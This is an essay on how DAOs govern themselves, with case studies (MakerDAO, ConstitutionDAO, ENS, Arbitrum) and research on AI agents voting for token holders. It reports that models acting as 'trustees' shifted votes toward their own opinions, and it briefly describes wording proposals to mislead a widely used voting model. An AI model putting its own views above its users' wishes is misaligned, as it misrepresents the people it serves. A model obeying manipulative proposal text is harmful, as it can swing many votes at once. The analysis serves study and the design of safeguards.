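Attacks and emergencies don't show how well DAOs do their ordinary work. A DAO can succeed by surviving, by looking after its money, by making decisions that even the losing side accepts, or by giving its users a good service. According to ForkLog's *‘Good’ or ‘nothing’?* (2026), how quickly proposals become actions matters too. A DAO can do well on one measure and badly on another. Survival is an unreliable measure by itself, since a DAO may close because it has successfully finished its only job, or stay open only because nobody bothered to close it.

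### How MakerDAO covered its losses

MakerDAO, which renamed itself Sky in 2024, runs a lending program on Ethereum. In March 2020, borrowers had to lock up ether worth at least 150% of their loan, which they received in dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. If the ether's value fell below 150% of the loan, the program auctioned the ether, and traders' bots bid for it in dai.

Suppose someone had borrowed 100 dai against ether whose value then fell to $149. In a normal auction, a bidder would pay 113 dai, enough to cover the debt and a 13% penalty, for about $113 of the ether, and the borrower would get back the other $36. But on 12 March 2020, ether lost more than 40% of its value within a day, and Ethereum became so congested that many bots' bids did not get through. Some bidders won auctions by offering nothing. In such an auction, the borrower would have lost all $149, and 100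 dai would have stayed in circulation with no ether backing them.

MakerDAO had a rule for such a shortfall. Once its reserves ran out, the program created new MKR, the DAO's governance token, sold it for dai and destroyed the dai. By the end of March it had sold about 21,000 MKR for 5.3 million dai. The sales increased the supply of MKR by about 2%, so the people who voted on the program's risks also paid for the loss.

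The recovery depended on people as well as code. MKR holders voted to postpone the sale so that buyers could prepare, and they gave bidders more time in later ether auctions. Traders also had to provide 5.3 million dai. Madhwal and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that a DAO's resilience depends on its auctions, the network and outside markets as well as its voting rules.

The rescue protected people who held dai, but not the borrowers, who had lost more than $8 million of ether to bids of zero. In September 2020, MKR holders voted against compensating them. The voters would have paid for any compensation themselves, and borrowers had no vote unless they also owned MKR.

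Compound had a harder time in September 2021, when its members approved an upgrade with an error that paid out COMP tokens by mistake. Madhwal and colleagues point out that the repair had to go through the same slow procedure as the upgrade, and that pausing a program cannot recover tokens it has already paid out. MakerDAO had decided in advance who would bear a shortfall, so its members only had to decide how to run the sale.

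MakerDAO, now called Sky, has survived and grown since then, but it is less clear that its members are in charge. Camila Russo argues in The Defiant's *Is ENS Drama the New Nail in the Coffin for DAOs?* that its co-founder, Rune Christensen, still holds most of the real influence.

### ConstitutionDAO and its refunds

In November 2021, ConstitutionDAO raised $47 million in ether to buy an original printing of the US Constitution at Sotheby's. The investor Kenneth Griffin won the auction with a bid of $43.2 million. The group had more than that, but its organizers believed a higher bid would leave too little to insure, store and transport the document. They offered refunds and disbanded the group the same month.

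A smart contract collected the money, issued tokens to contributors and later exchanged the tokens for refunds. A small team of organizers did nearly everything else, including dealing with the auction house and deciding when to stop bidding.

Ethereum's fees made the refunds expensive. One contributor reported paying $70 in fees to give $200 and another $70 to get it back. The median contribution was $217, so for many people a refund was hardly worth claiming. Weeks later, about $23 million was still in the contract.

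ConstitutionDAO did what it had promised with the money, but it was an easy organization to govern. Its contributors all wanted the same document and had the same claim to a refund for each dollar they gave. If the group had won the auction, it would have had to decide where to display the document, who would pay for its care and whether to sell it. Contributors could easily have disagreed about all of these.

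The tokens also kept trading after the group disbanded. In January 2022 they were worth about $300 million, more than six times what the group had raised. A high token price is therefore poor evidence that a DAO is working.

### ENS and its founder's votes

The Ethereum Name Service has had a DAO since November 2021. Its contracts register names and collect fees automatically, and token holders control upgrades and prices. People do most of the other work. ENS Labs develops the software, and the firm KPK invests the DAO's savings, called the Endowment. governance.kpk.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.46] [Social] 2026 Endowment Investment Policy Update*, put the policy for those investments to a vote. Other contractors built a voting website and publish monthly accounts, according to ENS DAO (2026).

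This arrangement worked well enough that an expert in ForkLog's article listed ENS among the successes. In June 2026, an executive at ENS Labs proposed having a foundation with a five-seat board manage the DAO's spending, its own tokens and the Endowment. Supporters argued that members should not have to vote on every operational decision. In the forum thread *[Temp Check] Next Era of ENS DAO*, one member welcomed a stronger foundation as the DAO's agent but wanted the DAO to keep control of the treasury.

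Nick Johnson, the founder of ENS, supported the proposal and delegated about 3.26 million tokens to himself. That was about half the active voting power, according to The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026). The delegate Lefteris Karapetsas concluded that "there is no DAO anymore".

Johnson's votes also decided the future of the DAO's security council. Any four of its eight members could cancel a proposal, but the council had no other power. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* passed in an off-chain vote. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, then put the renewal to a binding vote, which Johnson blocked single-handedly. Council member Brantly Millegan had already said he would prepare a veto of the foundation plan. After the renewal failed, another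 community member proposed dissolving the DAO, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*.

The protests led ENS Labs to narrow the plan. The Defiant's *ENS Scales Back Plan to Move DAO Treasury Control to New Foundation* reports that the new draft limited the foundation's initial grant to 1 million ENS tokens. In August, token holders still gave the foundation control of the $65 million Endowment, with a nine-day delay during which a security council can cancel a transaction.

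In Johnson's defense, he voted with tokens he owned, under rules that everyone had accepted. The final plan also lets token holders appoint and remove the foundation's directors and decide on upgrades, prices and constitutional changes. But if Johnson keeps half the active votes, the other token holders can hardly remove a director he supports. ENS has a useful service and substantial savings, but its members had less control than they thought, because the largest holder had not been using all his votes.

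### The retreats of 2025 and 2026

Several other projects have stopped using their DAOs. Jupiter, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, suspended all votes in June 2025. Its team said the DAO was not working as intended and that trust had broken down. ForkLog reports that Jupiter planned to resume votes in 2026, then postponed them until 2027. Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape digital artworks, left its DAO and blamed inefficiency.

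Scroll, another network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, suspended its DAO after the DAO's leader left. According to ForkLog, people were unsure which proposals were under consideration. In late July 2026, L2BEAT's *Governance Review 102* listed Scroll among the projects with no significant governance news that week. Even an organization that is supposed to run on code needs someone to keep track of proposals and bring them to a vote, so one person's departure can disrupt it.

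Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, proposed to shut down. It blamed a series of security incidents that had left its dollar token with "no viable path back to parity" (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims*). On the last day of the first vote, only two people had voted. Abracadabra then cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000 (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*), and the second vote passed. A quorum that low made the approval almost meaningless, though few members may have had a reason to vote by then.

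The company behind the voting website Tally closed in 2026 after more than five years. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, said in the announcement that the company had expected thousands of decentralized projects with millions of active participants, but that crypto businesses had mostly found customers in payments and speculation. Tally had also dropped a plan to sell its own token, partly because it was not confident it could keep its promises to buyers.

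Bertram gave another reason in an interview summarized in TodayOnChain's *'Gensler and Biden were just better for crypto,' says Tally CEO*. Under the previous US administration, regulators were more likely to treat a token as a security if its value depended on a central team. A DAO helped a project argue that it had no such team, and demand for DAOs fell once the threat of enforcement faded. If Bertram is right, some DAOs closed because their founders had wanted legal protection more than members' opinions. One of the founders in ForkLog's article also says some projects had used their DAOs mainly as a legal shield.

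Tally's closure did not end voting at the DAOs it served, because their contracts and records are on blockchains. New operators took over the website, and Cactus (2026) announced its new name in June. According to Dennison's *End of Arbitrum Support on Tally*, Arbitrum's foundation chose to build its own site instead, using AI to write the code. But replacing a website takes work. When another voting platform, Decent, announced that it would close, a DAO member calculated in *Migration to a New Onchain Governance Platform* that their DAO had four working weeks to move. Tally could not directly warn many of its smaller customers because it had never collected their contact details.

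Other DAOs still vote but have each concentrated the work in one company. In December 2025, Uniswap decided to move the Uniswap Foundation's teams into Uniswap Labs. Aave's members approved a plan that put funding and development under Aave Labs, with a $25 million grant. Two long-standing contractors left because they objected to the company's control, and a third left over its budget and Aave's new version.

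Russo's article argues that decentralization is essential for a blockchain such as Ethereum but often unnecessary for the applications built on it, where a focused team can work faster. This makes sense for designing a website or fixing software, but is less convincing for deciding who pays for a loss, as in the case of MakerDAO's borrowers. Moving power to a company doesn't solve that problem, since a company might have treated the borrowers no better.

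### Do large holders slow a DAO's growth?

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) uses a mathematical model and data from 570 DAOs to examine whether concentrated power generally harms DAOs. Individual cases can't answer that question.

In the model, a whale can pass a proposal that benefits the whale but makes the platform less valuable to everyone else. The other holders all oppose it, so the whale needs half of the tokens. The whale has to weigh the private gain against two main costs, the fall in value of the tokens it already owns and the expense of buying enough extra tokens to win. Leaving out the cost of selling the tokens afterwards, the proposal is worthwhile for the whale if:

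private gain > *θVy* + *c*(½ − *y*)²

Here *V* is the value of all the tokens, *θ* is the fraction of that value the proposal destroys, *y* is the whale's initial share and *c* measures how expensive it is to buy tokens quickly. The last term is zero if the whale already has half. With *V* at $100 million, *θ* at 20% and *c* at $50 million, the whale needs the following gain:

| Whale's initial share | Loss on its own tokens | Cost of buying more | Private gain needed |
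|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| 30% | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| 70% | $14 million | $0 | $14 million |

The most dangerous whale is therefore a medium-sized one, with enough tokens to win cheaply but not enough to suffer most of the damage. On a more valuable platform, any whale has more to lose. Tokens that are hard to buy also offer protection, mainly against smaller whales. If *c* doubled, the holder of 10% would need to gain $18 million instead of $10 million, but the gain needed by the holder of 50% would not change. Making voters lock up their tokens also helps because it gives a whale less time to sell them after a harmful vote.

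Han and colleagues tested these predictions on Snapshot votes from July 2020 to September 2024. They compared how concentrated the votes were each week with the next week's growth in deposits. When votes were one standard deviation more concentrated, growth was 3.9 percentage points lower. The effect was weaker on larger platforms. Where the top three voters had less than half of the votes, deposits grew faster if the token was harder to trade.

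The 3.9-point figure overstates the relationship for a typical DAO because it uses only part of an equation in which the effect weakens as concentration rises. Under the full equation, the same increase in concentration, centred on the average DAO, is associated with weekly growth about 2 points lower. That is still a large difference. If it lasted a year, the more concentrated DAO would end up with only about a third of the deposits of an otherwise identical one.

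A DAO's decline could also cause its votes to become more concentrated. Han and colleagues measured concentration among the votes cast, which rises when small voters lose interest in a failing DAO, even if nobody buys a token. To address this, they looked at 138 DAOs that had given away tokens, which usually spreads out the votes. But a giveaway can also attract users directly. Taken at face value, the estimates from these DAOs also imply that concentration slows growth only when it is well below the sample's average, so they add little support for the main result.

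Weekly deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster at DAOs that adopted staking, including rules that give more votes to people who lock up their tokens for longer. Some of this may be automatic, since locked tokens can count as deposits. User numbers also grew 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points faster, which is better evidence of a real benefit. At Curve, however, the locking rule led many members to hand their votes to Convex, so rewarding people for holding tokens longer can still concentrate power.

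### Why token returns may not reveal bad governance

Madhwal and colleagues found almost no connection between governance and the returns on DAO tokens. In a sample of 27 DAOs, changes in the price of Bitcoin explained 25.9% of the variation in monthly returns. Adding voting concentration and the number of delegates raised this to only 26.2%. Token prices tended to fall relative to Bitcoin around the end of a vote, but the evidence that the vote itself had an effect disappeared when the researchers excluded overlapping periods.

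This can be true even if whales slow growth, because the token's price may already reflect bad governance. Suppose one DAO will pay $10 a year per token, and another will pay only $6 because a whale takes the rest. Investors who want a 10% annual return will pay $100 for the first token and $60 for the second. Both then return 10%, although bad governance has made the second token worth $40 less.

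If so, concentration should still be linked to the total value of a DAO's tokens. Madhwal and colleagues found no clear link either, but they had data on only 28 DAOs, too few to detect a moderate one reliably. DAOs with more delegates and token holders did tend to be worth more, perhaps because successful projects attract more people.

The two studies also measured different things. Deposits can grow without making money for token holders, and a token's price can rise because of speculation, as ConstitutionDAO's did. Han and colleagues tracked concentration weekly. Madhwal and colleagues measured it once, in October 2026, and compared it with returns going back to 2021, so a DAO that a whale took over in 2025 would count as concentrated for the whole period.

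### The DAOs missing from the data

Both studies leave out most failures. Han and colleagues started with 705 DAOs that had made at least ten proposals and kept only those with a token listed on a major price website. Madhwal and colleagues studied 54 DAOs, less than 1% of the organizations on Tally. Many of the excluded organizations were tests or were never serious projects, but others may have collapsed before anyone could measure them.

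Suppose 100 DAOs start with a dominant holder. Seventy collapse before their tenth proposal, and the other 30 grow by 10% a year. Another 100 start with widely spread votes, and 40 of them collapse while the other 60 grow by 5% a year. A study of only the survivors would suggest that dominant holders help DAOs grow, even though 70% of the DAOs with a dominant holder collapsed, compared with 40% of the others.

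The bias could also go in the opposite direction if DAOs with widely spread votes more often fail because members lose interest before the tenth proposal. The same problem affects lessons from MakerDAO and ENS. Both had committed founders and a product people used, but so did Jupiter, which stopped holding votes and kept its exchange running. To find out which rules help a DAO survive, researchers would have to follow a group of DAOs from the day they opened, including those that never held a vote.

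## What happens when AI agents vote in a DAO?

Few people vote in DAOs, largely because studying a proposal takes more effort than most holders think their votes are worth. An AI agent can easily read every proposal, so an obvious remedy is an AI delegate, an agent that votes for one or more token holders. Arbitrum's DAO ended up testing this idea with 7 million votes, although its members had approved something else.

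### Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum

In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year to a voting pool run by Event Horizon, a team that builds voting software. According to a proposal on Goverland, the pool became the DAO's 19th-largest delegate and was meant to give a voice to people who knew Arbitrum well but owned few tokens. They could vote in the pool for free, and the pool then cast all its votes for the option most voters chose.

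Event Horizon had predicted a few thousand voters. In the first six months, only 10 to 15 took part in each vote on average. With ten voters, each had the equivalent of 700,000 ARB, and any six of them could direct the whole pool. After talking to users, the team concluded that extra votes were not enough to get people to read long forum threads, join calls and vote twice on the same proposal, once off-chain and once on-chain.

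About halfway through the year, Event Horizon introduced AI agents. After a user spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, their agent voted on every proposal. It read each proposal and the forum discussion, gave reasons for its choice, and let the user preview and overrule its vote. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150.

The team also had a security reason for the change. Someone had recently voted in the pool through fake accounts, so Event Horizon made the agents the only way to vote. People who wanted to decide for themselves had to tell their agent which option to choose. The team could read all these conversations, look for suspicious similarities and freeze groups of agents. It also offered to make the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a close vote. These were sensible precautions for a pool of borrowed votes, but the last one meant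 that the pool would vote only when it was unlikely to change the result.

### Three options for the DAO

In May 2025, L2BEAT asked the DAO how to respond to the change. Members could vote to keep 7 million ARB in the pool (option A), reduce it to 100,000 (option B), or close the pool and return everything to the treasury (option C).

Event Horizon justified the agents by arguing that "there is no inherent virtue in human action itself" if an agent votes as its user would have. The team asked whether the DAO would prefer 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy. The 90% figure was hypothetical, and the pool had far fewer than 10,000 agents.

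Many of the objections in the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* were about consent. The DAO had lent its votes to bring in more people, and Event Horizon had switched to AI without asking. The delegate Curia chose option C for this reason. Another delegate, SEEDGov, asked who controlled the pool's 187 active agents when only 18 people had voted in December.

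A critic in the same thread calculated that each participant had up to 50,000 votes without risking any money. Delegates who already had votes could get more by joining the pool. The critic also preferred human delegates because someone would at least be responsible for each vote.

Some members who favoured option A worried about the quorum, because the DAO was about to vote on lowering its quorum for constitutional changes and that vote itself needed a high turnout. The delegate Entropy abstained because it wanted to postpone the cut to the pool by a week.

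Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal, which it saw as a step towards a larger AI programme. The pool also voted on its own future, with 189 votes for option B, 25 for A, 3 for C and one abstention. The result may reveal little about what its users wanted, because the agents read the forum, where the team had backed the proposal.

Option B also won in the DAO as a whole, and the committee that held the tokens returned 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the thread. The blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* says the rest of the delegation later expired. But Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) listed the project as active, with 100,000 ARB, on 31 March 2026. The pool was still voting in autumn 2025, when it voted 317 to 64 for a plan to invest 8,500 ether from the treasury, according to Goverland. Each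 of those votes represented about 262 ARB.

The experiment showed that people are much more willing to set up an agent than to vote regularly. It is less clear whether the agents voted as their users would have. Event Horizon planned to ask users for feedback after votes and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but that measure would also count users who had forgotten about their agents.

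### Can a model predict how a DAO will vote?

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs: Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each proposal, software collected the text, the forum comments, the votes cast so far and the outcomes of similar proposals. The model's instructions were to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth.

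The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average voter. Capponi and colleagues concluded that the agent could be a viable substitute for an average voter.

However, most of these results were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and 99% in the median vote. If a DAO approves 92 of 100 proposals, a program that always votes yes will be right 92% of the time. Capponi and colleagues do not compare their agent with such a program, so it is unclear how much of its score came from understanding the proposals.

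The agent's accuracy also varied widely with the type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | Voters agreeing with result | Agent agreeing with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote on a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Other yes-or-no vote | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, including a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

If each row is weighted by its number of proposals, the voters' average is 88.1%, only about 4 points below the agent's 92.5%. The lower figure of 76.6% is not directly comparable to the agent's because it is an average over people who had voted at least five times, while the agent's is an average over proposals.

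Close votes are a harder test. In the 156 cases where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. It matched 58.1% of the yes-or-no votes in this set, where a coin toss would match about half. Some of these cases may be missed quorums or faulty records rather than close contests, because the winners averaged only 37.4% of the voting power, which is oddly low when three-quarters of the ballots were yes-or-no votes.

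In the close votes, the agent agreed on average with 66.8% of the people who voted but with only 45.3% of the voting power. This is more encouraging for small holders, because the agent seems to have sided more often with the majority of voters when large holders disagreed with them.

Copying the leading option explains little of the agent's success. The agent could see the votes cast so far, but it still matched 91.7% of results without them or the forum discussion. The model's training data may have included some of the older proposals and their outcomes, which could explain some of the matches.

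Capponi and colleagues also looked at how token prices moved after each vote. In yes-or-no votes on a change, the price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent supported and 45.7% of those the DAO made. The figures had to be similar because the agent and the DAO chose the same option in 99% of these votes.

The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini and may understand proposals much better. But even a model that predicted every result correctly could represent members badly.

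### Why predicting the winner is not enough

Suppose a whale with 15 million tokens supports a proposal. A thousand small holders have 10,000 tokens each, and 700 of them oppose the proposal while 300 support it. It passes by 18 million votes to 7 million. If the small holders instead let an agent vote for them, and it correctly predicts the winner and votes that way, the proposal passes by 25 million to none. The agent is 100% accurate by the standard of *DAO-AI*, but it has voted against the wishes of 700 of its 1,000 users, and the result shows no opposition.

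A better test would compare each agent's vote with the vote its user would cast after studying the proposal. Researchers would also need to report results separately for members in the minority. If 90 of 100 members support a proposal, an agent that always follows the majority is 90% accurate, but it misrepresents every member who disagrees.

### Personal agents and secret votes

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each member a personal agent, or AI steward, trained on that person's past actions. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, quotes the aim as "to solve the attention problem". The agent would handle routine votes and alert its user only to the most important ones.

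An agent may need to know about a person's savings, business or political views to vote as they would, so Buterin's plan keeps this information private in two ways. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers, which calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs would also let members prove they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice.

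Secret votes would make bribery harder, because vote buyers need to check how people voted before paying them. They would also stop small holders from copying large ones. But a briber might pay members for control of their agents' instructions, which would be worth more than a single vote because the agent keeps voting.

Privacy also conflicts with Event Horizon's method of catching fake accounts, which relied on reading users' conversations. The conflict would not matter under token-weighted voting, but a DAO that gave each person an equal vote would need another way to check that its voters were real.

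BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply from a rival voting project, agrees that turnout is low and that social pressure distorts votes. It proposes keeping votes secret but letting people decide for themselves how to vote. This would protect voters from pressure, but they would still have to read the proposals, and many don't have the time.

NEAR, another blockchain project, planned to introduce AI more gradually. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, its roadmap starts with AI assistants, then moves to AI delegates and ends with an AI chief executive. This order is sensible because members can check whether an assistant summarizes proposals accurately before they trust an agent with their votes.

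NEAR also has a steady source of money for its voting system, House of Stake, which receives new tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year. By contrast, x23.ai, which summarized proposals and tracked delegates for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025 to look for a more profitable business. Someone who relies on an agent to vote for years needs to know who will pay to keep it running.

### Stated wishes or long-term interests?

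An agent that knows its user well still needs a rule for cases where the user's wishes and interests conflict. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, approach this through an old debate in political theory. In that debate, a delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. (A DAO's delegates could act in either way.)

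Fulay and colleagues used GPT-4o to invent 100 Americans with detailed biographies. They then had four models vote for these people on 15 disputed policies, as well as on policies in five areas where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. In the delegate role, a model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how much each option would benefit the person. One version of the calculation was:

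benefit = *α* × short-term benefit + (1 − *α*) × long-term benefit

Here *α* is the weight on the short term. Suppose a DAO can either pay out its savings to its members or keep the money for future work. For one member, the agent estimates that paying out is worth 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, while keeping the savings is worth 50 and 60.

| Short-term weight | Pay out | Keep | Agent's vote |
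|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 52 | Pay out |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 46 | 58 | Keep |

The agent can therefore vote either way even if the member's circumstances stay the same. Its vote depends on the weight, which somebody has to choose, and on the model's estimates.

Those estimates tended to move votes towards the model's own opinions. Fulay and colleagues first asked each model for its view of the disputed policies without mentioning any voter. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view for 63% of the invented voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 83% when it acted as a trustee with a strong emphasis on the long term. For Claude Sonnet, the figure rose from 57% to 72%. Across the models, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

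On the questions where experts agree, trustees moved closer to the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This shift may not reflect better judgment, because the models' own views matched the experts' on all of these questions. A model that substituted its own opinion for the voter's would have produced the same improvement. The study also used invented people, so it cannot show whether real voters would be better off with a trustee.

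Many disputes in DAOs are about priorities, such as whether to burn tokens or fund grants, and experts have no settled answer. A trustee is riskier in these disputes because its votes may largely reflect the model's opinions. At Event Horizon, for instance, some agents opposed a grants programme because their users wanted the price of ARB to rise quickly. A trustee might have overruled those users as short-sighted, although wanting a higher price soon is a legitimate preference for someone who needs the money.

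It would be safer for an agent to follow its user's stated wishes by default and to ask before voting when it expects those wishes to backfire. Users would still need to pay attention occasionally, but far less often than if they read every proposal themselves.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

If every member has an agent, those agents will sometimes need to negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used five models and 77 scenarios to compare teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving all the users. None of the scenarios involved voting, but in all of them people made competing demands on something they shared, much as a DAO's members do with a treasury.

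The agents in a team could exchange messages, yet the coordinator did better in all four settings. With the model Claude Opus 5, three of the settings gave these results:

| Task | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a computing budget | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Merge code changes before a deadline | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
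| Book urgent patients into a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one person had a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the model GPT-5.6-sol, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents. Replacing inattentive people with agents therefore does not guarantee that everyone will take part, at least when the task requires more than casting a vote.

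Others acted too soon. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had seen it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the cases in which Opus 5 had failed. The agent succeeded in 73.1% of these cases when a rule blocked the order until it had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. A DAO could similarly require agents to read the latest forum comments and the final version of a proposal before voting.

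Better instructions also helped. At the clinic, adding three rules raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. One of the rules told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit. Separate agents can therefore work well if someone finds the right rules, but the rules that helped differed in each setting.

A DAO would have more trouble using a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues had decided beforehand what counted as a good outcome, but a DAO's members often disagree about that, so whoever wrote the coordinator's instructions would decide whose demands came first. Voting also needs less coordination than sharing a budget, because a contract can add up votes from agents that never communicate. A shared agent may be more useful earlier, for finding a compromise for members to vote on.

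### When many agents make the same mistake

Thousands of personal agents may be less independent than they look. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* called the lack of differences between agents one of the technology's greatest limitations. The team had found that written instructions alone changed an agent's reasoning only subtly, and that larger changes required further training.

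Event Horizon reported that 178 of 191 voters in the pool supported Arbitrum's quorum reform and that 79 of 96 supported a grants programme. The agents may have reflected their users' views, since the quorum reform was also popular with human delegates. But agents that reason alike regardless of what their users want could produce the same figures.

Under its own rule, the pool then cast all 7 million of its votes in favour of the grants programme, which hid the remaining disagreement. Dividing the votes in proportion would have given about 5.8 million in favour and 1.2 million against. Event Horizon later proposed using software that could split the vote.

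Similar agents also undermine the argument for preferring 10,000 of them with 90% accuracy. Suppose 5,400 users support a proposal and 4,600 oppose it, and 1,000 agents vote the wrong way:

| Who the mistakes affect | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each side | 5,320 | 4,680 | Passes |
| Only supporters | 4,400 | 5,600 | Fails |

Accuracy is 90% in both cases. In the first, most of the mistakes cancel out. In the second, a bias in the model reverses the decision, and adding more agents with the same bias would not correct it.

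The same problem arises when a question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code is safe. If 101 agents each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides some evidence that different inputs can make agents less alike. Groups of nine agents completed more of their eight jobs when they did not all choose the same option. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when every agent received the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The overall share of agents choosing the most popular option hardly changed, but the choices were spread more evenly among the groups.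 Varying the numbers had no effect with another model, Haiku, because every agent still chose the same option.

This was a test of coordination, where variety is useful in itself. In a vote, random variety would not make an agent represent its user more faithfully. Differences between agents would have to come from their users' values and knowledge.

Similar agents are also easier to manipulate. Someone submitting a harmful proposal could word it to mislead a particular model, test it privately on a copy, and publish it only once it worked. If thousands of members used the same model, one successful phrase could win all their votes, whereas a briber would have to pay each member separately.

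The usual measures of concentration would miss this danger. If 1,000 members used the same company's agent to vote, each from their own address, the blockchain would show 1,000 separate voters. A fault at that company or a deliberate change to its software could still change all their votes at once.

During the debate at Arbitrum, a representative of x23.ai suggested dividing the delegated votes among several AI providers and comparing their performance, as Optimism had begun to do. This would reduce the DAO's dependence on one company, but different companies' agents may still run on the same model. The DAO could require providers to disclose their models and limit the treasury votes it lends to agents that share a model. It could not easily apply such a limit to members who have agents vote with the members' own tokens, because an agent's vote looks the same on the blockchain as a person's.

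## Could an AI system administer a group's rules?

Other voters can outvote an AI delegate that misjudges a proposal, but an AI administrator's mistakes would take effect directly, because it would act on the group's money or rules. An administrator could do three jobs: turn a decision into code, carry out a decision, or interpret the rules when they are unclear. Members can test code before it runs and cap what an agent may spend. Checking an interpretation is harder, because people need one only when the rules give no clear answer.

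### Turning a decision into code

On-chain proposals need code, which few members can write. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a Compound proposal to change risk settings on Arbitrum. The proposal packs at least ten function calls into a message between two blockchains, and one wrong bit could cost money.

AgentDAO is a system of language-model agents that writes this code from a request in ordinary language. Suppose a member asks to let Compound's users on Arbitrum deposit up to 5,000 units of a certain token. AgentDAO takes three steps:

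1. It labels the parts of the request, such as the action, the token, the network and the new limit.
2. It finds similar requests with known solutions and uses them as examples to write a short program in DAOLang, a simple language that Ao and colleagues designed for DAO proposals.
3. It checks the program for errors, converts it into a transaction and runs the transaction on a simulated blockchain. If the result doesn't match the request, it returns to step 2.

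DAOLang accepts only contracts and functions on an approved list, so the model can't invent an address. If DAOLang can't express a request, another agent builds the call from the contract's published interface, without that protection.

Ao and colleagues tested the system on 155 proposals that Compound had carried out in 2023 and 2024, and compared its code with the original code:

| Result | Proposals |
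|---|---|
| Identical code | 102 |
| Different code with the same effect | 37 |
| Similar effect, but not the same | 4 |
| Wrong code, or none | 12 |

They counted 139 of these (89.7%) as successes. Without the step that writes DAOLang, the success rate fell to 12.3%. The success rate was 58.3% for the 12 proposals with actions that DAOLang could not express.

This is good enough for a first draft but not for code that runs unchecked. A reviewer could easily overlook the four near misses, which did almost what members had asked for. New proposals also have no original code to compare against. AgentDAO used GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better, but some failures came from ambiguous requests. If a proposal says to "lower the limit" without giving a number, no model can determine which number the members had in mind.

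Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* that AI could also flag proposals whose code differs from their description. Such a tool might have detected the extra function in the Tornado Cash proposal. But if the same model writes and checks the code, it may misinterpret the request the same way both times.

### Carrying out decisions

A smart contract can carry out a decision if every detail is settled, such as paying a fixed sum to a known address. An agent is more useful when choices remain, as in "hire an auditor for up to $50,000". Some agents already make such choices. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff for a San Francisco shop since April 2026.

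A DAO can use contracts to limit such an agent. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe permissions that expire or cap spending. If an agent can spend $5,000 a day and members need three days to notice a problem and stop it, they can lose at most $15,000. Members can't tell from the cap whether the agent spent the money well. Xia and colleagues observe that automation has become harder to verify as it has grown more flexible. Programmers can prove that a simple rule-based program matches its specification, but current methods can't do this for a large language model.

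### Nathan Schneider's change of mind

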